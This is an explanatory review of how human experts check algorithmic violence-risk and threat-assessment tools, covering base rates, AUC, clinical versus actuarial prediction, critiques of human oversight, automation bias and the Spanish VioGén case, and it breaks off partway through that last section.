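# Expert review of algorithmic threat assessments: how human checks are designed and whether they catch errors

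## What an algorithmic threat assessment is and where people check it

Algorithmic threat assessment is the use of software to flag or score people, or the messages they write, by how likely serious violence is to follow. Police forces, courts, prisons, child protection agencies, schools and AI companies all use it. Some systems produce a flag, which is a yes-or-no signal that somebody should look at a case, and others produce a risk score, which may be a number or a level such as low, medium or high. Most of the organisations that use these systems say that a trained reviewer checks the result before anyone acts on it. The reviewer can confirm the result, change it or dismiss it. The check is an expert review when the reviewer has relevant training or experience, or when a team from several professions does the work.

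People disagree about how useful these checks are, and researchers have rarely studied them directly. Much of the evidence comes from related fields, especially bail, sentencing and parole, where courts record both the scores and later arrests.

### Threat and risk

Threat assessment asks whether a particular person is moving towards an attack. The US Secret Service developed it to prevent assassinations, and schools, universities, employers and police units later adopted it. Seaward, Marchment and Gill, in *A Directory of Threat Assessment Models*, link its growth to two studies of past attackers, one on attacks against public figures and the other on attacks at schools. In both studies, the attackers had planned their attacks and tended to reveal their intentions beforehand, though rarely through an explicit threat. Many had a grievance or had suffered a loss, but they fitted no common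 profile. A threat assessment therefore starts from something a person has said or done. The case usually involves a particular target, and the assessor has little information and little time.

Risk assessment estimates how likely a member of a group is to offend. It happens at scheduled bail hearings, sentencings and parole reviews, whether or not the person has threatened anybody. The assessor looks at characteristics associated with later offending in past cases, such as age at first arrest or earlier violence, and works out the rate of offending among people with similar records. A man whose record puts him in a group where 30% reoffend may have no plans to offend.

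Software is now used for both jobs. Most risk tools in courts are simpler than the word "algorithm" suggests. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a well-known US tool for pretrial decisions, adds up points for nine factors, and the weights appear to come from an ordinary statistical regression. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI and judges, identified only one advanced machine-learning tool in real use, at the Pennsylvania parole board. In threat assessment, software is mostly used to find possible threats. Some teams wait for a teacher or a colleague to report someone, while others monitor online communications automatically. AI companies run classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, over their users' conversations.

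Nearly all published accuracy figures are for risk tools. In *Reliability and Validity of Risk Assessment Tools for Violent Extremism*, Brouillette-Alarie and colleagues (2025) looked for evaluations of tools closer to threat assessment. They found 20 eligible studies among 10,859 records, and five of the six tools in those studies leave the final judgement to a professional.

### The path of a case

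Hogan, Davidge and Corabian (2021) describe a hypothetical man called John in *On the Ethics and Practicalities of Artificial Intelligence, Risk Assessment, and Race*. John never attacks anyone, but an algorithm flags him as an imminent risk because of his neighbours' complaints to the police, his medical records and his online activity. Officers go to his home and find him agitated and aggressive, perhaps partly because they have come. He has a gun and ammunition, and his browsing history includes articles and forums about school shootings. The officers detain him and take him to a forensic psychiatric hospital, where a physician must decide separately whether to admit him.

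The case includes a flag, first review, expert review, decision and outcome, but in a poor order. Nobody examined the flag before the police acted on it, so the officers at the door were the first reviewers, and they reviewed it by confronting him. In a more careful procedure, someone reads the file before the visit. Who does each job varies by setting, roughly as follows.

| Stage | Police force | School | AI company |
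|---|---|---|---|
| Flag or score | Software scores a person from police and other records | Monitoring software raises an alert, or somebody reports a worry | Automated systems flag a conversation or an account |
| First review | An officer or analyst reads the file | An administrator or counsellor reads the alert in context | Trained staff read the conversation in context |
| Expert review | Threat investigators, often with a mental health professional | A team that may include a psychologist, an administrator and a police officer | Investigators, with mental health and behavioural experts for hard cases |
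| Decision | Close the case, monitor, visit, detain or refer for treatment | Close the case, offer support, supervise or call the police | Dismiss the flag, ban the account or notify the police |

The last column follows OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026). The other two columns simplify a good deal. NCITE's *Behavioral Threat Assessment and Management Programs* (2024), a study from a research centre funded by the US Department of Homeland Security, describes programs that vary widely, down to practitioners who work alone and telephone experts when they need them. In most models, though, the early stages aim to separate the many reports of low concern from the few that may be serious.

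Structured professional judgement is the recognised best practice at the expert stage. The professional rates a fixed list of evidence-based factors and then judges the overall risk without adding up a score. A flagged case may therefore go through two quite different assessments, first by the software and then by a professional, who sees only the cases the software flagged.

### Why most flags are false

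A false positive is a harmless case that a person or program treats as dangerous, and a false negative is a dangerous case treated as harmless. Reviewers can remove the software's false positives, but they can also add false negatives. In June 2025, reviewers at OpenAI looked at an account that the company's software had flagged, banned it, and decided that it did not meet the threshold for telling the police. The account's owner later carried out the attack at Tumbler Ridge in Canada.

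Suppose that 100 people in a population of 1,000,000 are dangerous. The software flags 90 of them, along with 0.1% of everyone else. Reviewers examine every flag, recognise 80% of the real cases and dismiss 95% of the false ones.

| | Dangerous | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Whole population | 100 | 999,900 |
| Software flags | 90 | about 1,000 |
| Reviewers pass on | 72 | 50 |
| Reviewers dismiss | 18 | 950 |
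| No reviewer ever sees | 10 | about 998,900 |

The reviewers see about 1,090 cases, of which 8% are real threats. They pass 122 of them on, of which 59% are real. They spare 950 harmless people any further action, but they also clear 18 dangerous ones. They never see the 10 dangerous people the software missed, so the software and reviewers together miss 28 of the 100.

The odds that any given person is dangerous start at about 1 to 10,000. The software flags 90% of dangerous people and 0.1% of harmless ones, so a flag multiplies the odds by 900 (90 divided by 0.1), to 9 to 100. The reviewers pass on 80% of real cases and 5% of false ones, which multiplies the odds by 16, to 144 to 100, the same ratio as the 72 to 50 in the table. Most of the software's flags are false, even though it is right about 99.9% of harmless people, because harmless people far outnumber dangerous ones.

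The same imbalance makes the percentage of correct decisions a nearly useless way to judge a reviewer. The reviewers in the example are right in 94% of the cases they see, but a reviewer who dismissed every flag without reading it would be right in 92%.

In *Assessing the Risk of Violence*, the forensic psychiatrist Mossman (2000) used the example of an airport metal detector to show how an accurate device can raise mostly false alarms. Of 1,000,000 passengers who walk through the detector, 1,000 carry weapons. The detector catches 999 of them but also sounds for 99,999 people with belt buckles and phones, so 99% of its alarms are false. Nobody minds much, because a false alarm delays a passenger by only a minute. A false alarm that brings armed police to someone's door does far more harm. Whether it is worth missing 18 dangerous people to spare 950 harmless ones depends heavily on what the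 organisation does to the people its reviewers pass on.

The total number of referrals does not show how many were real threats. Someone who knew only that the reviewers in the example had passed on 122 cases could not tell whether 72 or 20 of them were real. OpenAI announced in October 2026 that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September. Rijo (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company gave no number of users or conversations for comparison.

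In the example, reviewers correctly dismiss 95% of the harmless cases that the software flags. That would be hard, because these are the harmless cases that look most like dangerous ones. If the reviewers dismissed only 80%, they would refer 200 harmless cases along with the 72 dangerous ones, and only about a quarter of their referrals would be right.

The usual measure of how well a tool ranks people is the AUC (area under the curve). It is the chance that the tool gave a higher score to a randomly chosen person who went on to offend than to a randomly chosen person who did not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect ranking. The AUC does not depend on a threshold, the score above which a case counts as high risk. This makes it useful for comparing tools, but a good AUC does not show how many false alarms a given threshold will produce.

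Dyevre and Shahvaroughi collect AUCs for current criminal justice tools. A systematic review of six pretrial tools found values from 0.64 to 0.73. Another review of nine sentencing tools found 0.57 to 0.75 in studies of more than 500 people, with a wider spread in smaller studies. Studies of these tools usually count a new arrest or conviction as the outcome, which misses crimes nobody reported. Few check calibration, meaning whether 10% of the people with a predicted risk of 10% reoffend.

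The software in the example would need an AUC of roughly 0.95 or more. If its AUC were 0.70, and the scores of dangerous and harmless people followed two bell curves of equal width, it would flag about one of the 100 dangerous people at the same false alarm rate of 0.1%. To flag 90 of them, it would have to flag about 70% of the whole population. Such a tool is of some use to a court because a good share of the people who appear there will be arrested again. Finding a handful of attackers in a whole population requires a far more accurate tool, and later review, however careful, will not recover the people the software missed.

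### From unaided opinion to structured tools

For most of the twentieth century, a threat assessment was a clinician's opinion. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed 20 studies that compared clinicians' predictions of various kinds with mechanical rules, and the rules did as well or better in all but one. In a widely quoted finding, Monahan (1981), in *Clinical Prediction of Violent Behavior*, concluded that psychiatrists and psychologists were right in at most one out of three predictions of violence. He based this on five studies and limited it to predictions over several years about people in institutions who had a diagnosis of mental illness and a history of violence.

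Two years later, the American Psychiatric Association cited these findings before the US Supreme Court in *Barefoot v. Estelle* and argued that psychiatrists should not testify about long-term dangerousness. The Court allowed them to continue. Researchers then worked on improving the predictions.

One remedy was to limit what the clinician looks at. Monahan described an experiment in which psychologists predicted students' grades from four facts, and then from those four plus 18 more. They did worse with the extra facts but felt more confident. The tools that followed all specify which factors to consider and how to rate them. Actuarial tools then combine the ratings by a formula, while structured professional judgement leaves the professional to combine them. Desmarais and Zottola (2020) report in *Violence Risk Assessment* that the two kinds predict about equally well.

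The "wrong two times in three" figure is somewhat less damning than it sounds, for the reason the metal detector example shows. In one of Monahan's studies, which Mossman reexamined, clinicians predicted violence from 49 people, and 35% of them were violent within five years. That was about three times the 11% rate for the whole group. The clinicians were also right about 92% of the 386 people they cleared. Across the four studies he could reanalyse, Mossman found an average AUC of 0.67, which is within the range for today's pretrial tools.

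That comparison spans different populations and decades, so it cannot show that the tools add nothing. For a long time, though, the evidence that they add something was weaker than commonly believed. Viljoen, Vargen and colleagues (2021), in *Do Structured Risk Assessments Predict Violent, Any, and Sexual Offending*, found that 89% of the original studies of unaided judgement had serious flaws. Many had treated decisions to release or detain people as predictions. Viljoen and colleagues (2025), in *Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments*, fixed the main problem with a meta-analysis of only those studies that directly compared tools with unaided judgement. Across 31 studies and 45,673 judgements, the tools' total scores predicted offending better than unaided judgement.

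Violence risk tools are much less accurate when they rate someone high risk than when they rate someone low risk. According to Palo Alto University's *What do recent meta-analyses reveal about the comparison of structured professional judgment*, 41% of people rated high risk go on to offend violently, while 91% of low-risk ratings are correct. Before reading a high-risk file, a reviewer should therefore expect that the rating is more likely wrong than right.

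### What "validated" can mean

Organisations often call a tool or procedure "validated", which can mean that the tool predicts, that the reviewer improves on the tool, or that the whole procedure prevents harm. Evidence for one of these claims does little to establish the others.

The easiest claim to test about a tool is that it predicts, but even this is difficult. If a judge jails a defendant, nobody finds out whether he would have offended on release. Outcomes are visible only for the defendants whom judges release, who differ from the rest. This is called the problem of selective labels. Occasionally an outside event reveals some of the missing outcomes. In the 1960s a US Supreme Court decision forced the transfer of the so-called Baxstrom patients out of secure hospitals, where professionals had kept them as dangerous, and few of them committed further violence. Researchers can also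 use differences between judges, as Kleinberg and colleagues did for bail in 2018. When a court assigns cases at random, strict and lenient judges see similar defendants, so the people whom lenient judges release show how some of those jailed by strict judges would have behaved. The method can't show how defendants whom even the most lenient judge jails would have behaved.

To show that a reviewer improves on the tool, someone has to compare the reviewer's results with those of the software alone on the same cases, counting both false alarms and missed threats. In the worked example, reviewers correctly clear about 53 harmless people for every dangerous person they wrongly clear. Most people would probably call that an improvement if being flagged led to a police raid, but might not if it led to a talk with a school counsellor.

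Prevention is the hardest claim to establish, as John's case shows. He was detained and attacked no one, so the records show a false positive. That may be correct, or the police may have stopped a massacre. Hogan and colleagues point out that it would be circular to count him as a success because the algorithm was confident he was a threat. If an attack was prevented, software that learns from its results would still treat the case as a false alarm and give similar people lower risk ratings. OpenAI's statement that its referrals "are making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots" is hard to establish for the same reason. Rijo notes that the company supported it with links to two news reports. One is about a Brazilian farmer whom police arrested over an alleged plan to kill his son, and whose lawyer denies his guilt.

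Researchers can avoid this problem by comparing cases that go through the procedure with similar cases that do not. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe the first randomised field trial of this kind in a court, which covered 1,891 cases. Judges received a PSA recommendation in some cases and not in others. They followed the recommendation 70% of the time, and their rates of false positives and false negatives for reoffending did not differ significantly from those of judges deciding alone. An earlier meta-analysis of 22 observational studies had found slightly less reoffending where agencies introduced risk tools, but more than half of those studies had a serious risk of bias.

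## Four views of what expert review can achieve

People who study or practise expert review disagree about what it is for. Threat assessors and many forensic psychologists think that experts should decide each case with the tool's help. Many prediction researchers have long thought that reviewers should almost never override the score. Some legal and technology scholars think that reviewers cannot do what policymakers ask of them, and community groups argue that the people who get scored should have a say in whether anyone uses the tool. The first two groups disagree about who should make the final decision in a case, while the other two ask whether the organisation should use the tool at all.

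### Experts should decide, with the tool's help

This is the thinking behind structured professional judgement. Its best-known instrument is the HCR-20, whose authors include the psychologists Kevin Douglas and Stephen Hart. The HCR-20's 20 factors cover a person's history, present mental state and likely future circumstances. The professional judges the overall risk and plans what to do about it.

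The case for leaving the decision to the professional goes roughly like this:

1. A tool uses only the facts that its designers chose and somebody recorded. Other facts may matter more in a particular case.
2. A score puts a person in a group and gives the group's rate of violence. It does not show what this person intends, or what would provoke or calm him.
3. The purpose of an assessment is to prevent violence, so somebody has to work out what to do about this person.
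4. Professionals can find the missing facts and plan accordingly, as long as a structured list keeps their attention on what matters.
5. A professional should therefore make the decision and treat the score as one piece of information.

Sreenivasan, DiCiro and colleagues (2022), in *Addressing Systemic Bias in Violence Risk Assessment*, point out that several actuarial tools count an arrest even if prosecutors dropped the case. Several also count both the arrest and the conviction for one incident. A professional who reads the file can see what these tools miss, such as that prosecutors dropped a case or that two entries describe the same incident.

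Hogan and colleagues, two of whom work at a government threat assessment centre in Alberta, put more weight on prevention. They argue that software can learn to read chest X-rays because the patient either has the disease or does not, and taking the X-ray doesn't change that. With violence, the assessment can change the outcome, as the police visit may have done in John's case. Risk tools, which mostly use stable characteristics, also give little idea of what a person will do next week or what would stop him.

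Hogan and colleagues also discuss a hypothetical young man called Kyle, who becomes interested in cannibalism after watching *The Silence of the Lambs*. An algorithm flags him using public information, and a physician detains him in hospital. Kyle calls this a terrible injustice. Whether he is right depends on facts that weren't available to the algorithm. The physician can ask him whether he has a particular person in mind, talk to his family, and find out whether he has made any preparations. They add that the physician has a duty to make this assessment anyway, just as she would if a police officer had brought Kyle in on a hunch.

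Hogan and colleagues accept that validated tools consistently beat unaided opinion. But this view assumes that professionals can tell which of the extra facts matter, which is doubtful. The psychologists in Monahan's experiment plainly could not, since they predicted grades worse when they knew more about the students. Professionals can also misread what they see. Sreenivasan and colleagues warn that clinicians may mistake Black Americans' distrust of them for paranoia, and cite two Black psychiatrists who argued decades ago that there was good reason for such distrust.

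### The score should stand except in rare, defined cases

Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, separate two tasks that people who argue for experts treat as one: collecting facts and combining them. It may take a skilled clinician to notice that a patient is withdrawn, but that observation can then go into a formula, which will give it the same weight every time. A clinician who combines the facts in his head weights them poorly and inconsistently. Two reviewers, or one reviewer on different days, may therefore reach different answers on the same file. This variation is often called noise, and on this view most overrides add to it.

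Grove and Meehl also answer the usual objections. They point out that professionals who say they use both methods must still choose when the two disagree. If an equation predicts that Jones will do well at dental school and the admissions committee predicts that he will do badly, the school has to either admit him or turn him away. Grove and Meehl also reject the claim that group statistics are irrelevant to a unique individual. They give the example of a prisoner who is forced to play Russian roulette and can choose between a revolver with one bullet in its six chambers and a revolver with five. The prisoner should care which one he picks, even though he will play only once.

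They also reply to the point about prevention. People choose a treatment or a police visit because they expect it to make violence less likely, and that expectation is a prediction. People who predict badly will probably choose badly too. This seems right, although a formula that predicts reoffending does not by itself show which intervention would work.

The best argument for overrides comes from Meehl himself, in 1954. Suppose that a sociologist's equation gives Professor X a 0.84 probability of going to the cinema on Friday night, but the sociologist then learns that the professor broke his thigh bone a few days ago and is in a hip cast. It would be foolish to stick with the equation. Each such fact may be too rare for anyone to have included it in the formula, but there are many of them, and together they could affect a good number of cases.

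Professionals who overrule a score often believe they have found a fact as decisive as a broken leg, which would overturn a formula's prediction that a man will go to the cinema. Grove and Meehl think they are usually wrong. Anyone can confirm that a leg is broken, and everyone knows that a man in a hip cast does not go out to the cinema. The special circumstances a parole board notices are seldom so easy to confirm or so clear in their effect. A board that overrules a score because a prisoner seems to have changed cannot be sure that he has changed, or that such a change prevents crime.

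They support this with simple arithmetic. When the professional and the formula agree, they are right or wrong together, so any difference in their accuracy must come from the cases where they disagree. If the outcome is yes or no, exactly one of them is right in each of those cases. Let *d* be the share of all cases in which they disagree, and *q* the share of those disagreements in which the professional is right. The professional's accuracy exceeds the formula's by *d* × (2*q* − 1), which is positive only if *q* is more than one half. Professionals do not, on the whole, beat formulas, so when they depart from the formula they are right no more than half the time.

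This does not show that every kind of override is bad. Many disagreements have nothing to do with a special fact and arise only because the professional weighed the ordinary facts inconsistently. These could hide a smaller number of good overrides. Suppose that a parole board and a formula disagree about 200 prisoners:

| Why they disagree | Cases | Board right | Formula right |
|---|---|---|---|
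| The board knows a special fact | 40 | 30 | 10 |
| The board weighs the same facts differently | 160 | 60 | 100 |
| Total | 200 | 90 | 110 |

Overall, the board does worse than the formula by 20 cases. Forbidding all overrides would make it match the formula. If it overruled the formula only when it knew a special fact, it would do better than the formula by 20 cases. Grove and Meehl therefore want professionals to keep the power to overrule but to set a high threshold for using it. In 1996 they knew of no study that had tested whether this would work.

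A rule of this sort has to define the exceptions in advance. Some are easy, such as when the file belongs to another man of the same name, or when a stroke has paralysed the person since the tool scored him. A harder case is a man with a low score who has told a friend the date he will attack his workplace. A threat assessor would call that a broken leg, but Grove and Meehl would presumably want to know how reliable the friend is and how often people who announce a date go through with it.

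In-Mind's *Risk assessment tools and criminal reoffending*, an article in a psychology magazine, describes a case that shows what a firm rule might prevent. In 1993 a Dutch court sentenced Thomas to four years in prison and involuntary treatment in a secure hospital for an arson in which nobody was hurt. Because professionals judged him too dangerous to release, he was held for fifteen years, until 2008. A modern risk tool would probably have rated him low, but many professionals at the time believed that arsonists were deeply disturbed and very likely to reoffend, so they might well have overruled it. They may also have been protecting themselves, since In-Mind notes that evaluators may raise someone's risk level to avoid blame for a later crime. Nobody can know what Thomas would have done if he had been released in 1997.

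A weakness of the arithmetic is that it counts all errors equally. Suppose a reviewer raises ten people from low to high risk, and three of them turn violent. She was wrong about seven, but many people would accept those mistakes to catch the other three. Someone who trusts the formula can answer that if missed attacks are so much worse than false alarms, the organisation should lower its threshold for everyone rather than let each reviewer lower it for the people who worry her.

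A more serious limit is that, as Grove and Meehl concede, nobody can use a formula that does not exist. Courts have tools that researchers have tested on thousands of defendants, but a team assessing a threat against a named colleague usually has nothing comparable. The case for letting the score stand is therefore much stronger for bail and parole than for threat assessment.

### Reviewers cannot do what policy asks of them

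Threat assessors and prediction researchers both assume that a reviewer can improve on the software at least sometimes. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, doubts that governments can rely on this. He examined 41 laws, guidelines, manuals and court rulings that call for a human check on government software. Some restrict decisions made by software alone, some stress that staff may use their discretion, and some require "meaningful" human involvement. He argues that all of them rest on the assumption that the check works.

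Green doubts human review partly because agencies buy the software to get better predictions than their staff can make, then ask the same staff to find its mistakes. Judging a prediction can be harder than making one, particularly if the reviewer cannot see how the software reached it. Green argues that people do this job badly and that training helps only in part. The promise of a human check also reassures legislators and the public, so an agency can adopt a tool that it would otherwise have to defend on its merits. He concludes that a human check should not by itself make a doubtful tool acceptable.

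Green finds the same confusion in the case of Eric Loomis, whom a Wisconsin court sentenced after seeing scores from COMPAS, a commercial risk tool, that put him at high risk. The state's Supreme Court upheld the sentence in 2016, partly because the judge would have imposed it without the scores. But scores that only confirm what a judge would have done anyway serve no purpose. To improve sentencing, they have to change some sentences, and in those cases a court could not say that the judge would have imposed the same sentence without them.

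Another criticism is that the person nearest to an automated system takes the blame when it fails, even if she had little control over it. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares this person to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The person absorbs the blame and so protects the reputation of the technology.

One of her examples is a self-driving Uber test car that killed a woman crossing an Arizona road with her bicycle in March 2018. The software had failed to recognise her as a pedestrian. The Volvo's own braking system would probably have stopped the car in time, but it was off while Uber's software was driving. Within days the local police chief told a reporter that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. The driver, who may have been looking at her phone, was partly to blame, but Uber had given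 her a job that people are known to do badly, watching a machine that nearly always works and taking over instantly when it does not. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) reports that she was later charged with negligent homicide, and argues that a "human in the loop" now shifts liability in the same way from the companies that provide AI systems to their users and contractors.

Elish does not think the operator always takes the blame. In the 1980s a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses, and the blame fell on the manufacturer. The machine's operators could not see the fault, and the press reported the accidents only after months of inquiries. A moral crumple zone is more likely when an accident is public at once and the operator could see that something was wrong. A reviewer who dismissed a flag on someone who later killed people would be in that position.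 The attack would be in the news the same day, and the file would name her as the reviewer.

Green's main case comes from Detroit, where police arrested an innocent Black man after a facial recognition system wrongly matched him to a suspect. Facial recognition identifies people rather than predicting what they will do, but here too software produced a lead that officers were supposed to check. The three companies behind the system blamed the officers, as did the police chief, who said that "it wasn't facial recognition that failed". The department disciplined the detective and his commanding officer. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, and he and his colleagues had chosen to use it in a largely Black city, even though there was local opposition and the system was known to perform poorly on Black faces.

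A defender of expert review could say that the Detroit case shows only that the officers did a bad job, and Green agrees that they could have investigated more thoroughly. Nor does a 96% error rate by itself show that the software was bad, since even good software produces mostly false flags when real cases are rare. But it meant that everything depended on the officers' check. The department's leaders needed some reason to believe that their officers could reject 24 wrong matches for every right one, and the arrest suggests that the officers could not.

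Green proposes that an agency should have to justify a tool in two stages before using it. He does not want to ban all software, or to abolish the human check and let the software decide.

The agency would first publish a written case for the tool. Some uses would be off limits altogether, and Green thinks that police facial recognition should be one of them. For the rest, the answer depends on how far the tool has earned trust through open and rigorous testing, and on how much the decision turns on individual circumstances:

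| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Tool is less trustworthy | People mostly or wholly decide, with software only where research shows that it helps | People decide alone |
| Tool is more trustworthy | Software mostly or wholly decides | People mostly or wholly decide, with software only where research shows that it helps |

If people and software are to work together, the agency would also need evidence that the people can perform their role. Green suggests experiments with members of the public and then with practitioners, followed by continued monitoring once the tool is in use. Without such evidence, the agency should assume that the human check does not work.

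In the second stage, the public or an elected body would have to approve the agency's case before the agency could use the tool. Green bases this stage on an ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which since 2018 has required city departments to get the city council's approval before they use surveillance technology.

Threat assessment would probably fall in the table's category of decisions that people make alone, because attacks are too rare for a tool to build much of a track record and much depends on the circumstances. The table is less helpful for software that only searches for cases, because no human could read everything the software scans. Rejecting the software for that job would mean waiting for reports from friends, teachers and colleagues, which may be reasonable but leaves some threats unseen.

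### The people who are scored should have a say

Green's second stage gives the public a vote. Some community groups go further and object to certain tools however well they work. Green cites the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, a Los Angeles group, among critics who hold that predictive policing violates basic principles of justice and that greater accuracy would not fix this. If they are right, better review could do harm by making the tool harder to oppose.

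One view is that the people who are scored should have a say, partly because of what the tools measure. *Risk Assessment*, an explainer from the criminal justice news site The Appeal, points out that most tools learn from arrests, which depend on where the police patrol and whom they stop as well as on who commits crimes. A reviewer can check that the file is correct, but she cannot tell from it how many people did the same things elsewhere without being caught. Somebody must also decide how many harmless people may be treated as dangerous in order to catch one who is. Forensic training does not qualify anyone to make that decision for everyone else, so on this view the people who will suffer from the mistakes should take part in it and be able to refuse.

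Bradley Bridge, a public defender in Philadelphia, told reporters that someone the police have arrested once is more likely to be arrested again, and not necessarily because he has done more than anybody else. Each arrest can raise his score. A reviewer who checks his file will see that every arrest happened and that the tool added the points correctly, so she will find no error, even though the score may be unfair.

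Review also cannot settle what is fair, for a mathematical reason. In a hypothetical example, two neighbourhoods have 1,000 people each, and police will rearrest 400 people in the heavily policed one and 200 in the lightly policed one. A tool flags 400 people in the first and 200 in the second, and in both places 60% of those flagged are later rearrested.

| | Heavily policed | Lightly policed |
|---|---|---|
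| Later rearrested | 400 | 200 |
| Flagged | 400 | 200 |
| Flagged and rearrested | 240 | 120 |
| Flagged but not rearrested | 160 | 80 |
| Share of people not rearrested whom the tool flagged | 27% | 10% |

People who are flagged are equally likely to be rearrested in both neighbourhoods, and the tool catches the same share of those who are rearrested. Yet someone who stays out of trouble is more than twice as likely to be flagged if he lives in the heavily policed neighbourhood. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica made a similar complaint about COMPAS, saying that its false alarms fell more heavily on Black defendants. Northpointe, the company that developed the tool, answered that high scores were about equally predictive for Black and white defendants, and both claims can be true. The Appeal leaves it to policymakers, and ultimately to the communities they represent, to decide whether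 Northpointe's kind of fairness is good enough.

Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, similarly criticises research on human oversight for usually focusing on whether the judge, doctor or caseworker still exercises good judgement when software is involved, and less on whether the person being judged can understand the decision, question it or change how it is made.

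The legal scholar Christopher Slobogin, whom Sreenivasan and colleagues cite, argues that a well-validated algorithm is the fairest way to treat people of equal risk alike, even if it rates more people of colour as high risk. He too admits that police and prosecutors can distort the data.

It is also unclear who should speak for the community. The people a tool flags are often neighbours or relatives of the people they might hurt, and a woman whose former husband has threatened her may want the tool to flag more people. The people who are scored are usually a minority, so a public vote could go against them. Green designed his procedure for government agencies, so it would give no say to people whose conversations an AI company scans.

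### Where the views agree and where they part

The four views agree more than their arguments suggest. Hogan and colleagues, Grove and Meehl, and Green all accept that a good statistical tool can predict better than an expert's unaided opinion. None of them wants software to make the final decision in every case. Even Grove and Meehl would overrule it for a "broken leg", a rare and decisive fact that the tool doesn't take into account. They would also agree that having the right to overrule a score doesn't show that reviewers use that right well.

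Hogan and colleagues, who work with the police, also agree closely with critics of policing about the data. They say that nobody can now simply assume that arrests and convictions are fair measures of what people have done.

Everyone who discusses record-keeping wants it improved. Grove and Meehl suggest that a clerk or a trainee could tally each clinic's hits and misses. In-Mind proposes that evaluators write down their reasons for every override. Green proposes checking overrides for racial disparities.

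What remains in dispute is mostly a matter of fact:

- Do reviewers defer to the score? If they do, they are not contributing the extra knowledge that is supposed to justify giving them the decision, and Green is right that the check offers false comfort. Prediction researchers would mind less, because deferring to the better predictor is more or less what they recommend. But a reviewer who always defers will also miss the broken legs.
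- When reviewers overrule the score, are they right? Threat assessors expect that they often are, and Grove and Meehl expect that they usually are not. A useful test has to separate overrides that rest on a special fact from those that only weigh the same facts differently.
- Do teams do better than single reviewers? A psychologist, a teacher and a police officer will know different things about a case. But Grove and Meehl regard a case conference as one more informal way of combining facts, and an expensive one. Meehl once estimated that a conference at a veterans' hospital cost at least 12 times as much as having a supervised clerk apply a formula.
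- What do victim and community advocates add? They might know facts that nobody else in the room knows, which would make decisions more accurate. They might instead make the procedure more legitimate without changing its accuracy, and evidence for one of these benefits would not establish the other.
- Can outsiders measure any of this? Grove and Meehl make it sound easy, and for parole it may be. It is much harder when a successful intervention looks the same in the records as a false alarm. Critics of the police would add that an evaluator who uses arrests as the outcome may only be measuring how well the tool predicts the police.

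## Do reviewers defer to the score?

A professional's extra knowledge about a case is wasted if she accepts every score. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated result and either discount evidence against it or not look for any. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, is to reject a machine's advice even when it is good. Experiments have found both, but it is hard to tell how common each is among people who review real cases.

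### Acting on bad advice and missing what the machine missed

Automation bias produces two kinds of error. An error of commission is acting on wrong advice despite evidence that contradicts it. For example, a police officer might raid a harmless man's home after a false flag, even though the file shows that the software confused the man with someone of the same name. An error of omission is overlooking a problem because the software did not flag it. A teacher might ignore a pupil's alarming essay, for instance, because the school's monitoring software raised no alert.

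Much of the early research took place in simulated cockpits. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, gave 80 students a simple flight task. Half had a computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended actions, and half had only the instruments. The computer was very reliable but not perfect, and the students without it did better. According to Aviation Today's *safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000), the response rates of the students with the computer did not come close to those of the students with only instruments.

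*Automation*, a report on a related experiment, found that when the computer handled an event correctly, people did modestly better with it than without it, so pilots should not necessarily switch their computers off. Whether the computer helps overall depends on how often it fails and how much harm its failures cause.

Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested professional pilots. Making some of them accountable for their performance had no significant effect, but pilots who said they felt accountable were more likely to check the computer against other instruments and made fewer errors. Pilots also tended to remember seeing confirming signs that had not been there. Similarly, a reviewer who sincerely reports checking the file may be mistaken.

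Pilots can catch a computer's mistakes more easily than reviewers of threat assessments can. If the computer reports an engine fire, the pilot can check the engine's instruments, but a reviewer has no instrument that shows whether a man is going to attack his former employer.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the evidence on AI risks, cites a newer experiment by Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), *Bias in the Loop*. The researchers asked 2,784 online workers to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly copied from company reports. They had written the AI's suggestions themselves, so they knew which were wrong. Each worker checked ten figures, but the researchers counted only the last seven, four of which were wrong.

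Workers caught 82% of spelling errors, such as swapped digits, and about 77% of figures copied from the wrong row or column. They caught only 31% of the errors that they needed to understand the rules for counting emissions to spot. All the workers saw suggestions, so the experiment can't show how many of these mistakes they would have made on their own. They probably missed some errors because they didn't know the rules, rather than because they deferred to the suggestions. The errors that matter in threat assessment are probably more like the rule errors than like swapped digits.

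Half of the workers had to supply the right figure whenever they rejected a suggestion. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that this made them less likely to correct errors. It also made them less likely to reject suggestions that were right, and their overall accuracy was slightly higher (68% against 66%). The extra work seems to have discouraged them from rejecting suggestions, whether right or wrong.

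Workers who had expressed a favourable view of AI a week earlier missed more errors than the sceptics did. A bonus for the most accurate workers made no clear difference, and neither did seeing three wrong suggestions at the start.

These workers had no stake in the figures and no experience of the job. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found much weaker evidence of automation bias in three studies where experts did tasks that matched their real work, and none in another four such studies. So the laboratory results may overstate how much a trained threat assessor defers, although a few studies of other professions are not enough to establish that.

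### VioGén

In January 2022, Lobna Hemid told police near Madrid that her husband had beaten her with a piece of a broken shoe rack. An officer entered answers to 35 questions into VioGén, the software that most Spanish police forces have used since 2007 to assess the risk of further domestic violence. VioGén rated her risk as low. The police accepted the rating, and she went home without further protection. They released her husband after a night in jail. She won a restraining order a few days later, but her family and friends said he largely ignored it. Seven weeks after the attack, he stabbed her to death. The New York Times reported her case in an investigation that The Star republished.

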